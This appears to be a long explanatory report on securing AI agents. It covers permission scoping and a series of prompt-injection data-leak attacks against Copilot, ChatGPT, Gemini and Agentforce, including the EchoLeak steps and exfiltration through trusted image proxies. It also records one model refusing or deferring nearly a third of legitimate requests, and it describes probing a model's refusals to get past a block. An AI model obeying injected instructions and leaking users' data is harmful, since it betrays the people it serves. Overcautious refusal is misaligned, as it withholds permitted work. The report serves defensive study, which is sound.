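Someone still has to describe the subtask precisely. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access to online accounts, ordinarily records that a program may send email. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a permission does not specify who may receive the email or which task it is for.

### Permissions that last only as long as the task

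A company could also give an assistant only the permissions that each request needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted by risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each request needed raised this to 84.4%.

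However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The 84.4% figure includes these wrongly removed permissions as successes, so it overstates the benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model in the same role, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. There were only 100 test tasks. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can influence the description of a task can make the predicting model grant too much. The risk is lower when Dana types the request herself than when an incoming email starts the task.

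Agents do not reliably keep to narrow permissions on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, AuthBench, on which leading models withheld some access that tasks required and granted some that was unnecessary.

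Permissions should also end when the task does. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after the task is finished, and that a call that was acceptable as the first step of a long task may be wrong as the fiftieth. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that should no longer go out because the recipient's contact details have changed. Suppose Dana approves a payment on Monday for Friday, and on Wednesday the finance team removes the supplier's account from the register. The payment software has to check the account again on Friday before paying.

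*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping permissions to a minimum over time. An assistant might make one proper payment and then keep its access to the payment tool for a month. Every call in that month could pass its check, but an attacker would have the whole month to try to exploit the access. Short-lived permissions reduce this exposure, but they do little about the thief's email, which takes effect while Dana's assistant is paying the invoice and legitimately has the permission.

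Checking each call separately can also miss a harmful combination, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that the check should take earlier calls into account.

### Consent, purpose and other context

Critics object that fixed rules cannot account for context. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that an agent with legitimate access can still retrieve information it doesn't need, share it with an unsuitable tool, or act against its user's wishes. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a tool for sending money. Using it is appropriate when the user has asked for a refund, but it is theft when the user wanted an inbox summary. A rule written in advance must either allow the tool, which permits theft, or forbid it, which prevents refunds.

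This is a strong argument against relying on a list of tools. It is weaker against per-call authorization, which can check the recipient, the amount and whether a refund is due. Much of what people call context is recorded somewhere, and a fixed rule can look it up. Zhao and Lin's scoring software did this for every read and action in DeputyBench without using an AI model, even in the 21 of 100 tasks that depended on whether someone had consented. A company could apply similar rules before its tools run. Its rules would be harder to write, because Zhao and Lin designed their tasks to have clear answers. There may also be no record to check, for example if a customer consented by phone.

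*PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks tools that change data until the conditions in the company's policy are met, including the user's consent where the policy requires it. It requires facts to come from tools rather than from unsupported statements in the conversation. But a model decides whether the conditions are met, so the block can fail if the model decides wrongly.

Purpose is harder to check than consent, because the same information can serve several purposes. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that determines the purpose from the task open in the company's software, not from anything the model writes. In one example, the company is allowed to use a customer's income to classify them as "premium" for financing but not for marketing. The monitor blocks a marketing call that contains the classification, even though the call doesn't include the income itself.

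That works if employees choose a task from a menu. When Dana types a request in her own words, something has to infer its purpose, usually a model. *MetaPermit* (2026) limits the model to inferring five attributes of each call, which fixed rules then use to decide whether to allow it. Two of the attributes depend only on the user's request, so an incoming email cannot influence them. *ActGov* (2026) also uses a model to extract facts, such as where a value came from, and leaves the decision to fixed rules. *ToolFence* (2026) has a second model judge each call and refuse when it is uncertain. This brings back the risk of relying on a model's judgement, although the second model receives a structured description of the call rather than the whole inbox.

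A model's inference about what a user intends is safer if it can only reduce what the assistant may do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate, which can withhold a tool the user already has but cannot add one. If the model misreads the request, the assistant may lose a tool it needs or keep one it doesn't, but it cannot gain access that the user lacks. The certificate applies only to the tool call, so it does not guarantee that people will use the returned data for the purpose of the request.

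Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent carry out a task from information that gives it authority. If Dana asks the assistant to send a page of the plan to Anna, it can use a trusted staff directory to find out which Anna she means, but the words "send this to Anna" in the plan itself cannot authorise it to send anything.

Some norms are not recorded anywhere. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the relevant norms can be hard to identify in advance when an agent works in many settings at once. It adds that researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity for such agents.

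Suppose Lee asks an assistant to send the restructuring file to all the directors, one of whom has just emailed Lee that she is leaving for a competitor. Her permission to read the file lasts until the end of the month, so a fixed check would allow the message. A model that had processed her email might detect the problem. It would be reasonable to let the model hold the message until Lee confirms it, as long as the model could not approve anything the fixed check had blocked. But GPT-6.2 Astra refused or put off nearly one in three legitimate requests. If the model held requests that often, Lee might soon start approving them without reading them.

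## What vendor fixes removed and what came back, 2025–2026

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly used text from outsiders to make commercial assistants leak private data, as the supplier's email does with Dana's assistant. The vendors blocked these attacks, usually within months, and researchers then found others. How much safer the products became depends on what each fix removed.

### What a fix can remove

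An attack of this kind needs an entry, which brings the attacker's text into the context, and an outbound channel. Suppose outsiders' text can reach Dana's assistant through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations, and data can leave through loaded images, links, saved files and code that the assistant runs. If every entry works with every channel, an attacker has

3 × 4 = 12 routes.

The narrowest fix blocks one input. If the vendor filters out the supplier's email, the supplier can reword it, and all 12 routes stay open. Keeping outsiders' email out of the context would close one entry point and remove four routes. Closing an outbound channel, such as images, would remove three routes and leave nine, until the vendor adds a feature that can send data another way and the total returns to 12. To remove the vulnerability class, the set of flaws with one underlying cause, a fix has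 to stop outsiders' text from directing what the assistant does with private data, because all the routes depend on that.

These claims need different evidence. A tester can check that a vendor has blocked an input by sending it again. Resending an attack is not enough to show that an outbound channel is closed, because the attack may have failed only when the model did not follow that particular wording. It is better to replace the model with a script that tries to send data through the channel, much as Alhindi did with tool calls, and see whether anything arrives. Showing that an entry point is closed takes a similar check that outsiders' text no longer reaches the model's context.

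A single successful attack shows that a class of vulnerability remains. Failed attacks alone cannot show that it is gone, because the next attacker may try a route nobody tested. To show that, the vendor would need to explain how the design prevents outside text from causing a leak even when the model obeys it, and would also need testers who know the design and can adapt their attacks to it.

Outsiders can rarely run the better tests, because vendors fix cloud services on their own servers and seldom describe the changes in detail. Researchers mostly have to infer what a fix removed by seeing what still works afterwards.

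Microsoft has the longest public record, but it sells several products under the Copilot name. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the workplace assistant that Dana uses, Copilot Personal is for consumers, and companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. A fix to one may not protect the others. Most of the flaws have a CVE number, which identifies their entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and many have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard.

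### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operates. In January 2025 its research team, Aim Labs, found an attack that needed one email and no click from the victim. The team's own account is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack went as follows:

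1. The attacker sends an employee a long email with sections on subjects that staff often ask about, such as leave. Covering many subjects makes it more likely that Copilot's search will retrieve part of the email when the employee asks an ordinary question.
2. Microsoft's classifier, which is trained to detect injected instructions, lets the email through. The instructions read like a request to the employee and never mention AI.
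3. The employee asks Copilot something. The email enters the context beside the employee's own data, and its instructions tell the model to put the most sensitive information there into a web address.
4. Copilot normally removes links and images that point outside the company. The model writes this address in a less common notation, which the filter does not recognise.
5. The address is that of an image, so the browser tries to load it automatically. The page has a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server is not on it. Microsoft Teams is on it, however, and one Teams service would fetch whatever address it received. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server, delivering the stolen text as part of the address.

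The email also said not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal where the instructions came from. At Dana's company, the supplier could have learned the target price from the Q1 plan while Dana saw only an image that failed to load.

The researchers had first found a way to get data out through SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Sending the data through the Teams service avoided that step. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

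Microsoft attempted to fix the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in April 2025, found related problems in May, and finished the repair that month. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers and that it was adding "defense-in-depth measures", meaning further layers of protection (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (Intruder, 2025, *CVE-2025-32711*).

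Some of the changes are public. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the less common link notation from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Stripping blocks specific formats, while restricting outside messages could close a route of attack for companies that turned the option on. Their staff would then lose useful answers about suppliers' emails.

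Neither change removes this class of vulnerability, and Aim did not think Microsoft had removed it. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the basic flaw was that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thought the remedy was either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly.

### Instructions inside a link

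Varonis, another security company, found a different way into Copilot Personal. A web link can include text that fills in a search box when the page opens. In the Reprompt attack, the victim clicked such a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot followed its text as instructions, as if the victim had typed it. Taler (2026), in *Reprompt*, emphasises that one click was enough, and HackingPassion, a personal security blog, adds that the attacker could then keep control of the session indefinitely. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

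This entry point bypasses any defence that looks for instructions in emails and documents, because the attacker's words arrive as the user's own request, which the assistant is supposed to obey.

Varonis then tried the same technique on Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches company data, and was surprised that it worked (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). The link carried instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its title in an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such output into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image.

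The page's content security policy again blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft service that would contact it. This time the service was Bing, whose "Search by Image" function fetches and analyses a picture from any address the user supplies. Bing's servers requested the attacker's address, which contained the email's title.

In Varonis's worked example, the attack took only an email's subject line, but many services put security codes there. Taler lists salary information and acquisition plans among the other things an attacker could have obtained.

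Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Microsoft called the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a National Vulnerability Database score of 7.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported that the database's entry listed 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score.

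The evidence does not fully support The Next Web's further conclusion that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. Reprompt targeted a different product from EchoLeak and used a different entry route, so it did not test the EchoLeak fix. SearchLeak used the same entry route as Reprompt, but in a product that the Reprompt patch may never have covered. Microsoft had apparently closed the hole in its consumer assistant without extending the fix to its workplace assistant.

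Copilot Personal had a related flaw, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). A link again carried a prompt, along with an undocumented setting, and Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. According to breached.company, an attacker could take data from the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that the attack planted text in Copilot's persistent memory. United Nations University gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8 and says Varonis researchers found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action, until its answers revealed how to get around the block.

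Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft patched Reprompt, so the researchers can't have designed it to defeat that patch. But CoSnitch still needed its own fix, which Microsoft made on 18 August 2026, seven months after patching Reprompt and eight months after the report.

### A form in Copilot Studio

CVE-2026-21520, which has a severity score of 7.5, affected agents that companies build with Copilot Studio. Capsule Security found the flaw in November 2025 and called the attack ShareLeak. In its demonstration, an agent processed entries from a SharePoint form, and an outsider typed instructions into the form. The agent followed the instructions, looked up customer records in connected SharePoint lists and emailed the records to the attacker through Outlook. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026.

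The agent had permission to read the records and send email, and it used both permissions for the wrong person. The leak involved no image or trusted Microsoft proxy. According to Capsule, Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious, yet the data still went out.

Both ends of this route are hard to close completely, because the form has to accept text from outsiders and an agent that answers customers has to be able to email them. A vendor can block the wording that Capsule used or limit recipients, but the company that builds the agent is better placed to decide which recipients are legitimate. It can do this with, for example, the per-call checks that would have stopped the payment to account 999.

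### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team now belongs to Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three began as EchoLeak did. An outsider sent an email, and Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question, whether or not the employee had opened it. Microsoft's injection filters blocked direct commands to Copilot but missed instructions that looked like legitimate requests, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. EchoLeak's email had passed the filters in much the same way almost two years earlier.

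The attacks sent data out in different ways. In one, Copilot put confidential information in an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the information to the attacker's server. This attack required no click, whereas SearchLeak needed one to start.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Microsoft's background software then processed the file and followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in the team's tests, the requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

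In the remaining attack, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing network traffic. A customer who had read the documentation would have had good reason to think data could not leave this way.

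The researchers directed AI agents to find the flaws. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempt. Antipov notes that agents built with Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but that nobody has confirmed the flaw in them.

Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the Bing images on 15 November (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato had reported all three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the code interpreter fix took four to seven weeks and the Bing images fix took twelve to sixteen.

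| Case | Product | Entry | Data within reach | Outbound channel | Reported and fixed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, no click | Anything in Copilot's context | Image, through Teams | January 2025; May 2025 | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (National Vulnerability Database) |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Link, one click | The user's personal data in Copilot | Request to attacker's server | August 2025; January 2026 | – |
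| ShareLeak, CVE-2026-21520 | Copilot Studio | Form entry | Customer records in SharePoint | Email sent by the agent | November 2025; January 2026 | 7.5 (Microsoft) |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (Enterprise Search) | Link, one click | Email, calendar and files the user may open | Image, through Bing | Fixed early June 2026 | "Critical", 6.5 (Microsoft) |
| CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301 | Copilot Personal | Link, one click | Connected Gmail, Drive and Calendar | Outside server | December 2025; August 2026 | 8.8 (reported by United Nations University) |
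| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, no click | Data the user may open | Image, through Bing | July–August 2026; 15 November 2026 | No confirmed score |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, no click | Data the user may open | Link in a saved file | July–August 2026; 11 November 2026 | No confirmed score |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, no click | Data the user may open | Code with network access | July–August 2026; 17 September 2026 | "Critical", 8.6 (Microsoft), revised from 7.4 |

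Severity scores measure how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, not how much a fix removed. A score of 9.3 for a Copilot flaw in 2025 and 8.6 for one in 2026 are therefore not evidence that Copilot became slightly safer.

### Data that left through Microsoft's own services

In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack, the browser contacted a Microsoft service that the page trusted, and that service, not the browser, contacted the attacker. A content security policy can't prevent this because it controls only where the browser sends its request, not what Teams or Bing does next on Microsoft's servers.

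The list of trusted sites that Ravia printed in 2025 already included Bing. EchoLeak needed only the Teams service, but anyone reading the list could have asked which other sites on it would fetch a URL supplied by an outsider. A year later, Varonis found that Bing would do so. Taler therefore advises security teams to treat any trusted site that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data to leave.

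The published details do not establish that Microsoft fixed the Bing function in June and that the same function leaked again by August. Taler identifies SearchLeak's function as "Search by Image". Antipov calls the ReLeak channel similar to SearchLeak's, and Faisal says that Bing fetched the image, but neither names the function.

If SearchLeak used "Search by Image", Microsoft's June fix must have left that function able to contact outside servers, or closed it incompletely. If it used a different function, Microsoft may have repaired "Search by Image" properly but left another part of Bing that attackers could use in the same way. Either way, Copilot's page still accepted images from Bing, and some part of Bing still carried data to outsiders, less than three months after Varonis had shown the danger. Microsoft could have stopped SearchLeak without changing Bing, by no longer running prompts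 from links or by cleaning Copilot's output before the browser displayed it.

The saved files in ReLeak partly fit the same pattern, since Microsoft's background software made the request, but the code interpreter does not, because the code it ran contacted the attacker directly.

### New features as new exits

Reddy and Gujral say that at the time of EchoLeak, Copilot could not send emails on its own. By May 2026, Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for longer tasks, could send messages to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. Willison (2026) reported that these messages could contain images from outside websites, and that opening a message could leak data. An injected instruction could also leak download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's file store. The links worked without a further sign-in, so an attacker could fetch whole documents instead of only what fits in a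 web address.

Copilot's ability to run code created a similar problem. In August 2026, while Microsoft was receiving Cato's reports, the security company Rubrik published another attack that broke out of a Copilot sandbox (Lahav, 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*). The attack began when a user asked about a malicious document. It gave the attacker a live connection to the user's chat, through which the attacker could send prompts and use the replies to choose the next question. EchoLeak's attacker, by contrast, had to decide in advance what to ask for.

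A company might reasonably want an assistant that can save files, run code and email the user, despite the risk. Because of these features, Microsoft could close each reported channel and still have as many open as before.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Agentforce

The clearest example of a fix that researchers bypassed is in OpenAI's ChatGPT. In 2025 the security company Radware developed an attack called ShadowLeak against Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report. When a user who had connected a Gmail account asked for research on recent emails, hidden text in one message made the agent collect personal details from other messages and open a web address that contained them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company could not have seen it on its own network. Radware reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

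After the fix, ChatGPT would open a URL only exactly as it had received it, so it could not add stolen data to the end. Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, supplied a complete URL for each letter and digit and had ChatGPT open them unchanged, in an order that spelled out the data. This is slower than putting a whole paragraph in one URL, but still practical for short data such as a password or a target price.

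HackingPassion dates ZombieAgent to September 2025 and OpenAI's patch to December. An earlier fix had removed one way of putting data into a request but left the outbound channel open. The December patch restricted where requests could go as well as how ChatGPT wrote them. ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the address was already in a public index or the user had supplied it.

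Salesforce had a problem much closer to Microsoft's. Its Agentforce product lets companies build agents that work with customer records. The security company Noma Security placed instructions in an online form for sales enquiries, as Capsule later did in Copilot Studio. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put customer data in an image address. The content security policy allowed the image because its list of allowed domains included one that had belonged to Salesforce until the registration lapsed. The researchers had bought that domain for about five dollars.

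Noma called the attack ForcedLeak and gave it a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce took the domain back and, in September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Recovering the domain removed one route for leaking data. The enforced list is a broader fix, but it works only if every site on it stays trustworthy, and the forms still have to accept any text that strangers enter.

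GeminiJack, which Noma published in December 2025, was an attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's documents, email and calendars. Noma put hidden instructions in a shared document. When an employee ran a normal search, the assistant retrieved the document, followed the instructions and put the results of further searches in an image address, which the browser loaded. Google then changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems and separated it from a related search product. These changes went beyond a filter, but the published description is too general to show whether an outsider's document can still steer a search.

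The four companies built their products separately, so Microsoft's engineering alone can't explain the pattern. Each product put outsiders' text and private data in the same context and had some way to contact the outside world.

### How much the record proves

In January 2025, and again in the summer of 2026, an email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose its user's data. Any changes Microsoft made in between had therefore not closed this route for every customer, let alone eliminated this class of vulnerability. The planned control for keeping external emails out of Copilot is still not generally available.

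Copilot remained vulnerable to the same kind of email after it changed models and gained new filters, so an outdated model is unlikely to explain the problem. Ravia identifies Copilot's model in 2025 as GPT-4. By January 2026, Microsoft had switched on Anthropic's Claude models by default for most business customers, according to HackingPassion.

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". This is a stronger claim, and the list of attacks supports it less well, because researchers publish attacks that work. If Microsoft's changes had stopped nine attempts out of ten, Cato's three successes would still look the same in the table. The successes show that the defences had gaps, but working out how often the defences worked would require a full record of failed attempts, which no outsider has.

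The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. Copilot had many more users in 2026 than in 2025, and finding flaws in it brought researchers publicity. Cato could run AI agents against it, whereas Aim's staff had spent three months studying it. Better searching can turn up more flaws even if the product has fewer of them. But criminals can use AI agents too, so a flaw that became easier for Cato to find probably became easier for them to find.

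Fixes may have made attacks harder even where they did not make them impossible. EchoLeak needed only an email, whereas the later SearchLeak needed a click and a race against Microsoft's safeguard. But ReLeak, reported after June 2026, needed no click and worked through three separate channels. Measuring whether attacks came to require more effort would mean counting the attempts or working hours behind each successful attack, under the same conditions before and after a fix.

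Nobody has reported a criminal using any of these Copilot flaws. That is the best argument against alarm, but its strength depends on who would have noticed an attack. The employee saw at most a broken image. In the Bing and saved-file attacks, Microsoft's servers sent the request to the attacker, so a customer monitoring its own network would have missed it. Microsoft could check much more easily, and it said of both EchoLeak and SearchLeak that it had found no harm to customers or malicious use.

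The assurance that ReLeak affected no customers is weaker. Faisal's summary attributes it to Microsoft, but the article itself says only that Cato knows of no affected customers, and Cato has no access to Microsoft's logs. Microsoft's advisory says customers don't need to do anything. That is true of a repair on Microsoft's own servers, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the flaws before September or November.

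The companies that reported these flaws stand to gain if readers see the risks as serious. Aim's account of EchoLeak recommends Aim's own protective software, and Cato, Varonis, Noma and Radware all sell security products. There is still little reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because the assistants' vendors accepted the reports and changed their products. Broader claims call for more caution when they come with an offer to sell the missing safeguard, as does Ravia's claim that existing public safeguards do not prevent this kind of attack.

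Microsoft has been secretive about its fixes, and it may have made broad improvements that it prefers not to explain to attackers. Its discovery of further problems in May 2025 shows that it looked beyond the exact attack Aim had reported. But the code interpreter is a reason not to assume that it has made such improvements, because Microsoft had publicly guaranteed that no traffic could leave the sandbox, and outsiders found that data could.

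Microsoft has not claimed to have eliminated this class of vulnerability. Its statement on EchoLeak referred to "this issue", and it describes some of its own defences as only probabilistic. When Microsoft lists a flaw as "fixed" in an advisory, it is not promising that emails can no longer steer Copilot. Dana's company can reasonably treat the reported routes as closed, but it should still expect that a supplier's email might influence her assistant, and decide with that risk in mind which files and outbound channels the assistant can use.

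## Whether better detection or training can end prompt injection

Microsoft's injection filters missed the EchoLeak email in 2025 and the ReLeak emails in 2026. An obvious response is to build better filters, or to train models that won't follow instructions they find in an email. The argument that neither will end prompt injection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text.
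2. Detectors and training make attacks succeed less often, but do not bring the rate to zero.
3. Attackers can adapt their wording and try again cheaply.
4. These defences therefore reduce the number of incidents but leave the vulnerability class in place.

### Why databases could be fixed

SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker's text runs as part of such a command. Suppose Dana's company has a web page where suppliers type their name to see their orders, and careless software pastes the name into this command:

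`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE supplier = '[name]'`

If someone types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the database takes the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest. The page might then list every supplier's orders. A parameterised query prevents this. The software sends the command with a placeholder, and sends the name separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE supplier = ?`

The database parses the command without the name, so nothing in the name can change what the command means. If someone types SQL into the box, the database just searches for a supplier with that text as its name. The developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type, so this fix prevents this whole class of attack.

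David C argues that language models have no equivalent. When Dana asks for a summary, her request and the supplier's email become one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Software can mark where the email starts and stop outsiders from forging the mark. But the mark is just another input to that prediction, and nothing forces the model to treat the text after it differently.

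A database only has to compare the supplier's name with other names, but Dana's assistant has to interpret the supplier's email, and she may want it to do some of what the supplier asks, such as quoting an order number in the reply. Even if the model could always tell whose words it was reading, it would still have to decide which of the supplier's requests to carry out.

SQL injection persisted for years even though it had a complete fix. According to David C, these attacks were first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches from AI systems, where prompt injection has no complete fix.

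### Classifiers, marking and training

Developers train an injection classifier on examples of ordinary text and known injections. The classifier scores each new message, and software withholds messages that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also withholds more genuine mail. If a company receives 10,000 genuine emails a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would hide 100 of them from its assistants.

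A message's wording often doesn't show whether it is an attack. "Please include the price in your reply" is a normal sentence in a supplier's email. It is an attack only if it refers to a price the supplier shouldn't know, which a classifier that sees only the email can't check. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

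Text marking identifies the email as outside text that the model should not obey, with either a marker at each end or a special character between all the words. According to David C., Microsoft found that this makes injection harder. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats Dana's request after the email to keep the model on her task.

Training on an instruction hierarchy is meant to build the distinction into the model. The developer ranks the sources of instructions, typically putting its own rules first, then those of the company running the assistant, then the user's request, and last any text from emails, web pages and tools. The developer then trains the model on conversations where these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. This makes the model strongly inclined to follow the ranking, but no other software enforces it, and nobody can be sure how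 the model will respond to an email unlike any in its training.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers have often tested these defences against fixed sets of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) objected that a real attacker would adapt to the defence. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, choosing a suitable method for each. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and two address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

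In most of the attacks, a program proposed text, scored the system's response and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

On a benchmark's fixed attacks, success rates against text marking and prompt sandwiching were as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks beat both defences more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. They also got past three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the best one, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON reruns the model with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear, they probably came from the outside text. Attacks beat MELON 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

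These percentages do not predict what would happen to Dana's inbox. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work it would take, so they gave the attacker ample computing power and, for the classifiers, the confidence score after each attempt. A supplier emailing Dana would never see that score. But the contestants had only limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

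The Italian institute AI4I (2026) later found a similar gap when it tested jailbreaks. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all confirmed successes came from attacks that a second model rewrote after each refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

A more direct comparison comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of its Auto Mode, in which an automatic check replaces the user's approval of actions. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for the product, which succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

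According to Rehberger, his attack did not tell the model what to do. A classifier that looks for commands would therefore have missed it, and training the model to ignore outsiders' commands would not have stopped it.

### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Researchers obtained meaningful protection only by generating new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

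OpenAI now trains its models in a similar way. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 in a test of direct injection, where the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. Indirect injection, the kind that threatens Dana, was harder to prevent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts the same model's failure rate at about 0.05% against direct attacks and 3.77% against indirect ones.

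OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the next flagship model, cut the failure rate for indirect injections to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. However, the test uses GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red. The improvement was smaller on 1,810 attacks from public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. With 15 attempts per scenario, Astra's estimated failure rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

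The Gray Swan result is better evidence that the training works against unfamiliar attackers. But contestants wrote the attacks in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so the test does not show how well Astra would resist attacks designed specifically for it.

### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

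1 − (1 − p)^n.

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but over 100 attempts it gives

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39,

a 39% chance that at least one attack works. A security score therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.5% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of scenarios.

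An attacker who doesn't care which companies they compromise can ignore this complication. If they send one email to each of 10,000 companies with an average success rate of 0.5%, they will succeed 50 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

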